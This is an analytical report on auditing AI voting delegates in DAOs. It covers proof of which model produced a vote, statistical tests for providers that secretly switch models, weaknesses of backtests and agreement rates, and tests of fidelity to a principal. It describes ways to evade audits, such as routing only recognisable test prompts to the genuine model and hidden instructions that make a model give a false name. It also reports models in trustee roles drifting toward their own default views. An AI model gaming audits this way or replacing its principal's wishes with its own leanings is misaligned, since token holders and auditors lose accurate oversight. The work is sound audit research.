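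If an auditor reruns a Cybergov prompt and gets a nay where the record has an aye, this does not prove tampering. A matching vote also proves little, because there are only three options and a cheaper model will often choose the same one. Many reruns would be more informative. If 20 reruns all gave a nay, the recorded aye would need explaining. If they split 11 to 9, the vote was close to a coin toss, which holders might want to know even if the operator had followed every rule.

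*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom programs for graphics chips that make a model produce identical answers across runs and batch sizes, though it notes that repeatable methods are generally slower. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that providers use to run models has begun to include such programs. It also cites evidence that the type and number of chips can change a model's answers, so an auditor would need to know the hardware as well. A delegate that rents a model through a commercial interface depends on the provider to run these programs and disclose the hardware.

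### Stronger evidence about the model

Other methods could replace trust in the provider. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates three of them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives its ratings for strength of guarantee and maturity. The overhead figure for trusted hardware comes from a test by Cai and colleagues.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Guarantee | Maturity | Demonstrated cost or limit |
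|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution after a challenge | At least one honest challenger | 3 | 3 | A model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs, plus a waiting period |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | 2 | 5 | 3–15% less output per second for a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics holds | 5 | 2 | Just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens and 13 billion parameters |

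Re-execution means that other people run the same computation and compare results. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) proposes a version in which several operators each put up a deposit, run the same public model with the same software and settings, and submit signed results. A program on the blockchain accepts a result if, for instance, three of five operators agree, and takes money from operators who submit a different result or miss the deadline. Security depends on the operators being independent, because three who colluded could approve a false result and have the two honest ones punished.

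Hartnell and Battaglia recognise that the results may not match exactly. If the model produces a number, such as a score for how positive a comment is, they would accept answers within 0.01 of each other and use the median. This would not work for votes, because an aye and a nay have no useful median. If the model scored aye and nay almost equally, two honest operators could get opposite votes, and one could lose part of the deposit. A DAO could instead abstain when the scores were too close, but this would require access to them.

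The cheaper form of re-execution in the table assumes that a result is correct unless someone challenges it within a set period. This suits an agent that votes early, but the DeGov Agent votes shortly before the deadline, so a challenge might succeed only after voting has closed. Both forms of re-execution need a model that outsiders can run, which rules out most commercial models.

Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running in the protected part, and others can check that statement before they accept the result. In the test by Cai and colleagues, the protection reduced output by 15% for a single request and by about 3% for 64 requests at once, which is more realistic for a busy provider. This slowdown is acceptable, but the provider has to offer the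 service, and outsiders need reliable hashes of the model and its software to compare with the signed statement.

Karim rejected trusted hardware in his application because he considered it opaque, and preferred to publish everything. His objection has some merit, since researchers have broken the protection on some Intel processors. But trusted hardware can provide evidence of which model a provider ran, which publishing the files cannot show.

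A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. It can keep the model's weights secret, so a company could in principle prove that it had used the declared model without revealing them. Speed is the main obstacle. Xia and colleagues describe a system that needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token rationale would take twelve and a half hours, and Cybergov would need three such rationales.

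Xia and colleagues consider even 15 minutes far too long for agents that must respond within a second, but votes allow more time. A proof that took half a day could still arrive during one of ENS DAO's week-long on-chain votes, and Karim was considering having Cybergov wait a day or two before it even read a new proposal. Model size is a bigger obstacle, and Xia and colleagues conclude that no current method gives a strong enough guarantee for high-stakes decisions by large language models acting alone.

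A DAO could publish the results of these checks in a shared registry, such as the Validation Registry in the ERC-8004 standard for AI agents. But none of the three methods would reveal that the prepared text left out the $200,000 item. They can prove that the declared model processed a certain input, but somebody still has to compare that input with the proposal.

### Testing for a switched model

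If the provider offers no such evidence, an auditor can send it prompts and analyse the answers statistically. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, or a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting such substitutions.

One of them compares a sample of the provider's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. Let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which answers x and y contain the same token. If P is the provider's distribution of answers and Q is the trusted copy's, the test estimates

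MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are independent answers from the provider, q and q′ are independent answers from the trusted copy, and E is the average. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero. The auditor tests whether a larger value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original groups.

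For smaller models, this test detected a compressed version less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but only when the provider used the compressed version for most requests. When the provider used it for 20% of requests, the test flagged the provider about as often as it falsely flagged an honest one.

Other approaches also had weaknesses. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling original models from compressed versions. Asking a model for its name was unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it give another model's name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

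According to Cai and colleagues, comparing the probabilities the model gives to each token works better, although these also vary somewhat between machines. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, and the provider has to disclose the probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, Anthropic and several others did not disclose them.

Later tests use only the text of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish a switched model from an honest change of settings. Its test flagged 78% of cases in which the underlying model was different and only 8% of those in which the temperature had changed slightly. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was only set to reason for more or less time, so an auditor who looked only at the flags could accuse an honest provider. The estimated share of answers that came from another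 model separated the two better, at 0.53 for a real switch and 0.14 for the change in reasoning.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines services that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference service, then compares the reseller's answers with it. The benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT, whose weights are not public. The method also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model. It therefore suits a delegate that reaches its models through an intermediary, as long as the reference service is genuine.

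An auditor of an AI delegate could use the delegate's own archived prompts for these tests, because a provider would find them harder to recognise than famous benchmark questions. But the tests need many answers and measure the service as it runs on the day of the audit, so they cannot establish which model answered a single request months earlier. If someone switched the model for one important vote and then switched it back, a later test would not detect the change.

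### A sound record of a doubtful vote

Cybergov voted on a funding request that the proposer had submitted by mistake, titled "Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard", and followed with a corrected version as the next proposal. All three models abstained. In the posted rationales, Melchior's reason was that a request for zero DOT left nothing to evaluate, and Caspar's was to avoid endorsing or rejecting what it called a non-issue. A separate comment on the proposal's page reads "voted NAY as requested by the proposer". The proposal failed, with about 30.73 million DOT against and 10 in favour, according to Subsquare's *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*.

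An auditor with flawless evidence for this vote could confirm that the declared models had processed the declared text and abstained. That evidence would include the original text, a trusted copy of every prompt and a mathematical proof for each model. It would not show whether the Web3 Foundation wanted its 200,000 DOT to count against the faulty request, or whether voting nay would have been wiser.

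## Comparing an agent's votes with past decisions and their results

Researchers often judge whether an agent votes wisely by running a backtest, which has the agent vote on past proposals and compares its choices with what happened. They usually report an agreement rate, the share of proposals on which the agent's vote matches a chosen reference. The final outcome is the easiest reference to obtain because it is public. But an agent that matches the outcome may not faithfully represent a particular person, and the majority can be wrong.

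### How the DAO-AI agent voted

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) backtested an agent on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. Almost three-quarters came from Balancer (890), Aura Finance (825) and Aave (729), which run trading, reward and lending services respectively. The rest came from Arbitrum, Metis, Lido, Uniswap and 1inch. Most proposals offered two options, some with a separate choice to abstain, and 431 offered more. The largest category, with 781 proposals, covered adjustments to liquidity settings and supported assets, which tend to be routine.

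The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and four tools collected its inputs. The first fetched each proposal's title, text, options and votes from Snapshot. The second scored the forum discussion for support and tone. The third measured how the voting had unfolded, such as how often each option had led and whether one large vote had caused a jump. The fourth tracked the token's price and the protocol's locked value (the value of users' deposited assets) for three days before and after a vote.

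Under the prompt, the model had to pick the one option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth and explain the choice. It had to treat the vote count so far as one piece of evidence but decide independently. It also had to look up similar past proposals and treat a later fall in price or locked value as a sign of failure. The instructions did not specify a principal.

### Agreement by tokens and by headcount

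Capponi and colleagues measured the agent's agreement with voters in two ways. For a single proposal:

A = voting power behind the agent's choice / all voting power cast

H = voters who made the agent's choice / all voters

Two measures were averaged over all proposals: A, the share of voting tokens that agreed with the agent, and H, the share of voting holders who did. Suppose a holder with 700 tokens votes yes and two others, with 200 and 100 tokens, vote no. The proposal passes, so an agent that voted yes has matched the outcome, with A = 0.7 and H = 0.33. Which figure matters more depends on whom the agent represents.

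For people, the study calculates how often each voter ended up on the winning side. In the token-weighted version, each vote counts in proportion to the voting power behind it:

Human agreement = own voting power cast for winning options / own voting power cast on all proposals

The agent matched the final outcome on 92.5% of proposals, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. The two were nearly equal on the token-weighted comparison, at 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for human voters.

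That small lead is doubtful. The agent's figure is the share of other people's voting power that sided with it, while the human formula gives the share of a person's own voting power that was cast for the winning side. The reported mean of 0.908 and median of 0.96 for people also match the agent's mean and median for H in the study's tables. The numbers for people may be mislabelled, in which case the study contains no token-weighted result for them.

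The 16-point lead in the first comparison depends on averaging over voters. This gives someone who voted five times the same weight as someone who voted five hundred times, and the two may have voted on quite different proposals. The study also compares the agent with people within four groups of proposals.

| Type of proposal | Number | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
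| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

When groups are weighted by size, people match the outcome 88.1% of the time and the agent 92.5%, a lead of about four points. In the smallest group, the agent does worse than people.

### What a constant yes would score

An agent can reach a high agreement rate without reading the proposals. If 94 of a DAO's last 100 proposals passed, an agent that always votes yes scores 94%, which is higher than the DAO-AI agent's result.

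Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance if the agent and the DAO each said yes as often as they do, but independently of each other:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The constant agent always votes yes and the DAO votes yes 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.94 + 0 × 0.06 = 0.94. The observed agreement is also 0.94, so kappa is 0. A perfect match would give a kappa of 1.

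A second agent votes no on ten proposals, including four of the six that failed. It matches 92 outcomes, two fewer than the constant agent, so a dashboard that ranked agents by agreement would put the constant agent first, even though that agent doesn't read the proposals. The second agent's chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852, so its kappa is 0.068 / 0.148, or 0.46. Kappa is fragile here too, because it depends on six rejections. If the second agent's ten no votes had included three of the failed proposals instead of four, its kappa would be 0.32.

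Another correction is to calculate accuracy separately for each outcome, then average the results. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about US interest rates. "Unchanged" is the right answer in 78% of months, but always giving that answer scores only one third. On DAO votes, always voting yes would score 50%.

Real votes are nearly as one-sided as the example. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara examined 26,363 proposals from 457 DAOs in *Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations* and found that 87.2% had passed. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports that supporters held an average of about 96.8% of the voting power cast in DAOs on the Internet Computer, another blockchain platform. Capponi and colleagues do not report how many of their proposals passed, so readers cannot calculate the agent's kappa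 from their tables. But winning options drew an average of 94% of the voting power, and an agent that almost always voted yes could easily reach 99.1% agreement on the largest group.

Voting yes may not be the best simple rule. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023. The option that a proposal's author voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar option. The advantage was 27.1 points for an option that expressed approval and 7.7 points for the option listed first. The author's own tokens explain only part of the advantage for the author's choice. Among proposals on which both the author and others voted, that advantage was 45.6 points with the author's tokens and 29.7 points without them.

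These are associations, and some of the one-sidedness probably arises because authors drop or rewrite proposals that do badly on the forum. Still, an agent should do better than always voting yes or copying the author's vote, neither of which requires reading the proposal.

### A test with newer models

Jansen and Verdot came closest to repeating the backtest with newer models. They tested three OpenAI models on 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. Each model scored the yes and no options from 0 to 100 on a set of weighted criteria, and the option with the higher weighted total became the model's vote. The table adds kappas calculated from their counts, and two constant rules for comparison.

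| Voter | Yes votes | Agreement | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 67% | 0.18 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 55% | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52% | 0.18 | 76 |
| Always yes | 102 | 69% | 0 | 320 |
| Always no | 0 | 31% | 0 | 70 |

The most capable model agreed with the DAO's decisions least often, and always voting yes would have matched those decisions more often than any of the three models did. The kappas are almost equal, which suggests that the models were about equally good at telling which proposals would pass and differed mainly in how readily they voted yes. With only 102 votes, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so even the small advantage over chance is uncertain.

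The cost column uses the weights from Jansen and Verdot's argument for stricter models. They assign one point for rejecting a proposal that the DAO accepted and ten points for accepting one that it rejected. GPT-5 has the lowest total of the three models, but an agent that rejected every proposal would have an even lower one. Jansen and Verdot also cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which an AI's recommendations matched about 97% of past decisions, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing what share of those proposals passed.

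This is a loose replication at best, because PowerDAO had rejected 32 of the 102 proposals, an unusually high share, and the prompts had little in common with those of DAO-AI. GPT-5's low agreement rate could mean that it predicted PowerDAO's votes badly or that it applied better standards than PowerDAO's voters did, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### Access to the running tally

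An agent that can see the votes so far can match the outcome by voting for the leading option. By default, according to Balietti and colleagues, a Snapshot ballot displays the author's identity, the individual votes and the running tally. The DAO-AI agent's tools also included measures of voting dynamics that depend on the final result. One divides the largest single jump in votes by the winning option's final total, and another gives the share of later voting power that sided with the winner. If the model received these measures as described, it had a strong hint about the result, even though the prompt's heading describes the task as blind to it.

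Capponi and colleagues also tested the agent without the tallies and discussions, leaving it the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past proposals. It matched 91.7% of outcomes, compared with 92.5% when the tallies and discussions were included. Its choice differed between the two tests on 134 proposals, and including them produced about 26 more matches overall. If all 134 had been two-option votes, the added information would have made about 80 choices match the outcome and about 54 stop matching it.

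So the tallies explain little of the headline figure. This is weaker evidence of the agent's judgement than it seems, because an agent that always voted yes wouldn't need the tallies either. The study doesn't report how the agent performed without tallies on close votes, where they would matter most.

A high agreement rate would be poor evidence of judgement for a late voter such as the DeGov Agent, which also takes in poll sentiment. An operator could instead record the agent's vote before the poll opens, publish a hash of it, and reveal the vote after the poll closes. Balietti and colleagues suggest that DAOs worried about herding should hide interim tallies from everyone until voting ends.

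### Memory of past votes

Hiding the tally does not help if the language model learned the result from its training text. That text could describe any DAO vote held before the model's cutoff date, and perhaps the vote's consequences. Developers publish this date, which is October 2023 for GPT-4o, the larger model in gpt-4o-mini's family.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. On the 1,340 facts that simple guessing rules could not easily answer, GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time, against about 27% by chance, but it said it knew the answer to only 38% of all the facts. When the prompt told it to answer as if on an earlier date, the share of outcomes it said it already knew fell from 39% to 1% while its accuracy hardly changed, so an auditor reading those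 answers would have mistaken recall for prediction.

Published cutoffs can mislead as well. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021.

Comparing an agent's results before and after the cutoff cannot by itself show whether leaked answers improved its scores. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training text. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. A model has more relevant information about the world near its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage raises scores just as leaked answers would. They prove that the two effects cannot be separated without outside information, however many scores an auditor collects.

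An agent's partial memory of past results can badly distort a backtest. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its value without the leak to the true result, which cuts the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose an agent without leaked information would give a proposal a 60% chance of passing, and the proposal passes. With w = 0.5, the leak raises the forecast to 80% and cuts the squared error by 75%, from 0.16 to 0.04.

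Whether leakage changes a yes-or-no vote depends on how close the agent's estimate was to 50%. If an agent votes for whichever outcome it rates as more likely, a pull of only 0.08 towards yes is enough to turn an estimate that would have been 46% without leakage into a yes vote. Close votes are the most useful part of a backtest, but they are also the votes that leakage is most likely to change.

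Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. The auditor can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since skill without leakage should change gradually, or give the same questions to a second model that cannot have seen the answers and compare how the two models' results change over time. Using these methods on leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. A backtest can therefore be sound, but it needs a comparison of this kind, and DAO-AI reports none.

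Other checks require fewer resources. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test that gives a model only a company's name, ticker and a date, and records the probabilities the model assigns to "up", "down" and "unknown". A DAO could try the same with a proposal's title and closing date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's rationale into separate claims and checks when the information in each one became available, which would suit agents that publish rationales.

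Search tools can also leak results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. In a DAO, a proposal to renew a programme reveals that voters approved the programme. An agent that looks up similar proposals, as the DAO-AI agent did, could find the renewal proposal while voting on the original one.

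GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024, so it could have known some of the PowerDAO results. It matched barely half of all outcomes, so memory probably did not help it much. An auditor can rule out memory of the results by using votes that an agent cast before anyone knew them, such as Cybergov's dated votes on the blockchain, but such votes accumulate only as fast as a DAO makes decisions.

### Too few close votes

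*DAO-AI* counts a vote as contested if the winning option received at most 60% of the voting power, and only 156 proposals qualified. The agent matched the outcome in 54.2% of them: 58.1% of the 118 with two options and 42.1% of the 38 with more. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters on these harder cases, but they give no figure for human voters on the same proposals.

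The average winning share in this group, 0.374, is also odd. It would be at least 0.378 if every two-option winner had received at least half of the voting power, even if the other winners had received nothing. Errors in matching votes to outcomes or a large number of abstentions might explain the low average.

With 156 votes, the 95% confidence interval around 54.2% runs from about 46% to 62%, so the result is consistent with both random guessing and a fairly good agent.

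A larger sample could separate them. Suppose an agent is right on 55% of contested two-option votes. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where the agent is only tossing a coin, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real 55% agent. The standard values for those two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of votes needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

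That is five times as many contested votes as Capponi and colleagues found in eight DAOs. If contested votes stayed as rare, an auditor would need almost 17,000 proposals to get enough of them. Arbitrum finished five votes in July 2026, and at that pace, reaching that total would take about 280 years. With the 156 contested votes available, the same test could reliably detect an agent only if it was correct at least about 61% of the time.

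Even 780 might be too few, because the formula assumes the votes are independent, whereas related proposals tend to go the same way. It also assumes that somebody knows the right answer to each vote. The outcome of a close vote is a poor substitute for that answer, since one large holder may have decided it.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Disputed bets are hard cases with more factual answers. Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events. When users challenge a result, the question can go to a vote by holders of UMA, the token of a separate service that settles such claims. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputed markets, 259 of which had reached a final result. They prompted five language models to search only for information from before the UMA decision and to apply Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times,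 and its majority answer counted.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 89.6% of the disputes, Qwen Max on 89.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 88.0%. The first and third differ by only four cases, which is too few to rank the three models. GPT-4o agreed on 78.4%, and a version of it built for search agreed on 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases, but it disagreed with UMA in at least 18 of those.

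These rates are far above the 54.2% for contested DAO votes, but the tasks are different. Voters in a UMA dispute decide what happened and how the rules apply to it, while voters in a treasury vote decide what the DAO should do.

UMA's rulings are not always a reliable standard for scoring a model. In one market with more than $200 million in trades, traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters ruled that he had not worn a suit, and traders protested that the ruling was subjective. A model that agreed with the ruling would earn a point whether or not the voters were right.

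The study by Wen and colleagues has the same problems as the DAO backtests. They do not report how often always answering "no" would have matched UMA. They also appear to have relied on the prompt to limit the use of later information, and date limits on web searches can let such information through.

Wen and colleagues also asked four of the models to predict from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute. On a balanced set of 1,098 markets, the models' accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, while random guessing would give 50%. The models could interpret evidence once it came in but could not predict disputes. An AI delegate often has to make predictions, which is the harder task, because it votes on a loan or a grant before anyone knows how it will turn out.

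### Prices and deposits after a vote

Capponi and colleagues also tried to test whether the agent's decisions were good for the DAOs. They calculated how often the token's price and the locked value rose after decisions the agent endorsed, and compared this with the rate for the options that won.

| Type of proposal | Price rose: agent's choice | Price rose: winning option | Locked value rose: agent's choice | Locked value rose: winning option |
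|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 45.9% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Two options, no change | 52.2% | 47.9% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| More options, calls for a change | 49.7% | 46.0% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
| More options, no change | 32.0% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 54.3% |

The agent did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in three. The largest gap was in one of those three, price on proposals with more options and no change, where the agent's figure was 32.0% and the comparison figure was 47.1%. The study's text gives the agent's range for price as 46% to 52%, which omits the 32.0% result.

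Capponi and colleagues' table is too weak to support their conclusion that the agent's voting is economically valid. In the largest group, the agent chose the winning option 99.1% of the time, so both columns describe almost the same events. The smallest group has 71 proposals, too few to rule out chance even for the agent's worst result. It is also unclear from the study whether the agent's market data included the days after the vote it was deciding. If so, the agent could have used the same price movement that was later used to judge it.

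A token's price can rise after a vote for reasons unrelated to the vote. The study describes a correction that subtracts the return on a broad crypto index, which removes general market movements but not the effect of other news about the token. The dollar figure for locked value also rises when the deposited tokens gain value, even if nobody deposits anything. As a check, *Community Governance*, a study of votes on the Tron blockchain, measures locked value in both dollars and Tron's own currency.

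Three days is also too short to show some results. The firm that borrowed from Ines's DAO defaulted within a year, and the token's price might have looked healthy for months before that. The window can also miss earlier price changes, because if everyone expects a proposal to pass, the price may adjust before voting begins.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the losing option had won. If the price rises by 2% after a DAO approves a loan, it might have risen by 5% if the DAO had refused. When the agent votes for the losing side, any later price rise follows a decision it opposed, so the rise is not evidence for the agent's choice.

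Lo Monaco and colleagues use a stronger design, comparing proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike. They estimate that passing raised the token's return that day by about 4.7 percentage points. The estimate was most statistically significant with one particular type of fitted curve, and the median proposal in the sample drew only four votes. Because the result is an average over many decisions, it cannot be used to grade a single one. Using it to rate agents could even be misleading, because an agent that always voted yes would be on the side with the higher returns.

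### Delivery and scored forecasts

Tracking whether funded projects deliver would measure results more directly. A DAO could record whether each recipient produced the promised work, when, and at what cost. It could then compare the grants an agent supported with those it opposed. This record would cover only projects that received money, so the DAO could not score a no vote on a rejected project. A team can also deliver on time but build something nobody uses. No AI delegate seems to have a published record of this kind.

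Optimism, another blockchain network, tried judging grant decisions by locked value. In 2025 it experimented with futarchy, in which people bet on the effect of each option and the organisation adopts the option with the best forecast. According to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, forecasters picked five projects to receive 100,000 OP each, and Optimism compared them with projects chosen by its Grants Council.

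After about three months, locked value had grown more in the projects the forecasters picked. But *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that an apparent effect of receiving a grant seemed to come from the projects' existing trends. An agent that backed growing projects would look skilled by this measure, even if the grants achieved nothing. The sample was also small, and the grants may have affected projects that did not receive them.

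Unlike ordinary votes, the bets produced numbers that people could check later. A commenter on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* put the predicted increase at about $239 million and the actual increase at about $31 million. The market's forecasts may have ranked the projects well but greatly overstated their growth.

An AI delegate could publish forecasts with its votes and receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If Ines's agent gave the trading firm a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, it would score 0.0004 if the firm repaid and 0.9604 if it defaulted. One default would not prove the forecast wrong, but twenty defaults in a hundred similar loans would. Over many forecasts, an agent does best by stating its true estimates, so the operator who blocked a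 good loan and got lucky would gain little.

The comparison should include a simple alternative to the agent. Zhang and Stadie subtract a model's squared error from the crowd's, so a positive result means the model's forecast was more accurate than the crowd's. A DAO could use its human delegates' forecasts in place of the crowd's.

One proposal can yield several forecasts, for example about its cost, delivery date and number of users, so this evidence could build up faster than contested votes. But only forecasts about the option the DAO adopts can be tested against a result. If the DAO refuses a loan, the agent's estimate of the default risk remains untested. The scores also need checking, since Optimism had to revise its forecasters' rankings and rewards after an error in which 790 was counted as 7.9, according to *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*.

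## Testing whether an agent votes as its principal would

A backtest can show that Ines's agent usually sides with the majority, but Ines may not belong to the majority. Fidelity measures the agent against her instead. If a is the agent's vote on a proposal and v is the vote she would have cast, then

Fidelity = number of proposals on which a = v / number of proposals checked

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, make the same calculation across people, with one vote from each of several thousand voters. An average across people can hide very poor results for some of them. An operator with 1,000 principals and an average fidelity of 95% could be casting every vote correctly for 950 of them and every vote wrongly for the other 50.

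It is hard to find v, the vote Ines would have cast herself, because she delegated to avoid reading proposals and has little reason to form an opinion once the agent has voted. A test of fidelity has to get at least some of these missing votes from her, without taking more time and effort than she will accept and without the questions changing her answers.

The formula gives a spelling correction in the constitution the same weight as a $2 million loan, so a DAO might want a separate figure for large payments. The auditor also has to decide in advance whether an abstention counts as a mismatch. Like an agreement rate, fidelity means little unless it is compared with the score of an agent that always votes yes.

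### The vote now and the vote after study

Ines would vote for the loan if someone asked her today, but she might vote against it if she spent an evening looking into the borrower's missing accounts. If the two votes differ, an agent voting on her behalf can be faithful to only one of them.

People's views change when they engage with a subject. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after several kinds of discussion. When participants themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. When an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, the change was 13.9 points. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question. Even so, an auditor's verdict on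 an agent could depend on whether the auditor asks the principal for their views before or after the discussion.

Political theorists call a representative who mirrors people's expressed views a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement on their behalf a trustee. An AI delegate in a DAO could be either, despite its name. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 voter biographies that GPT-4o had invented. In the first role, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the second, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no. One version asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and combined the scores as

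U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The vote went to the option with the higher total. With α close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On issues without expert agreement, the trustee votes moved towards whatever the model favoured when it had no voter to represent. The share of votes matching this default rose from 57% in the delegate role to 72% in a trustee role weighted towards the long term for Claude Sonnet, and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Averaged across models, support for more immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92% in votes cast for the same invented voters.

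Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agree, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all of these issues, so either better judgement or a bias towards the defaults would have produced the same result. The voters were also invented, so they could not study the issues and cast votes of their own for comparison.

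This matters when an operator defends a mismatch by saying the principal would have agreed if she had read the documents. An auditor can run the agent's model on the same proposals without Ines's instructions. If the agent departs from her stated views mostly on proposals where the model's default vote does too, the supposedly informed vote is probably the model's own. Directly measuring how well the agent matches the vote after study takes a lot of work, because someone has to give a sample of principals the documents and enough time to read them, then ask how they would vote. The mandate should state which of the two votes the agent is meant to cast. Otherwise, the operator can choose whichever standard gives the better score.

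### Past votes and parallel votes

The easiest test uses votes the principal has already cast. The auditor hides some of them, gives the agent the rest, and checks its predictions against the hidden ones. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for company shareholders, cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes.

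An auditor can hide some of a principal's past votes and check whether the agent predicts them, but many of the DAO token holders who most want an agent have never voted. Those with long voting records are the ones who read proposals, and their votes may be easier or harder to predict than other holders'. Past votes are public, so the model's training data may include them. The auditor should hide the principal's most recent votes rather than a random selection, because later votes can reveal earlier ones. A holder without a voting record could answer questions about past decisions, as DRepTalk's users do, but may already know how those decisions turned out.

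Blind parallel voting avoids these problems by using live proposals. Ines and her agent each record a vote before either can see the other's, and the auditor compares them. Ines mustn't see the agent's rationale before she votes, since a fluent argument could change her mind and hide a mismatch. The test requires her to do the work she delegated, so it suits a trial period of a few weeks better than permanent use.

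The test also fails if no humans vote. MIT Media Lab's *Designing a Fair Curb-Use Policy* is one round on a platform that displays a machine decision beside a human vote. GPT 5.6 Luna favoured keeping kerb access mostly free in six of eight runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured fees that vary with demand in six of eight. The two options tied, and the platform declared the fees the winner. Because no human voted, the final result followed the machine decision, so the "same outcome" that the page reports for the two was inevitable.

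### Spot checks and overrides

A spot check asks the principal about a random sample of votes. If F is the agent's true fidelity and d is the margin of error the auditor will accept, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × F(1 − F) / d²

If an agent's fidelity is 95%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 73 checks, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 456. At Arbitrum's July 2026 pace of five votes a month, an auditor who asked Ines about every vote would need more than 14 months for the first estimate and seven and a half years for the second, and by then the operator would surely have changed the model.

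Even 73 votes is optimistic, because the formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the agent gets four of the 73 wrong, the Wilson interval, which is more reliable when there are few errors, puts its accuracy between about 87% and 98%. The agent could therefore be wrong on as many as one vote in eight.

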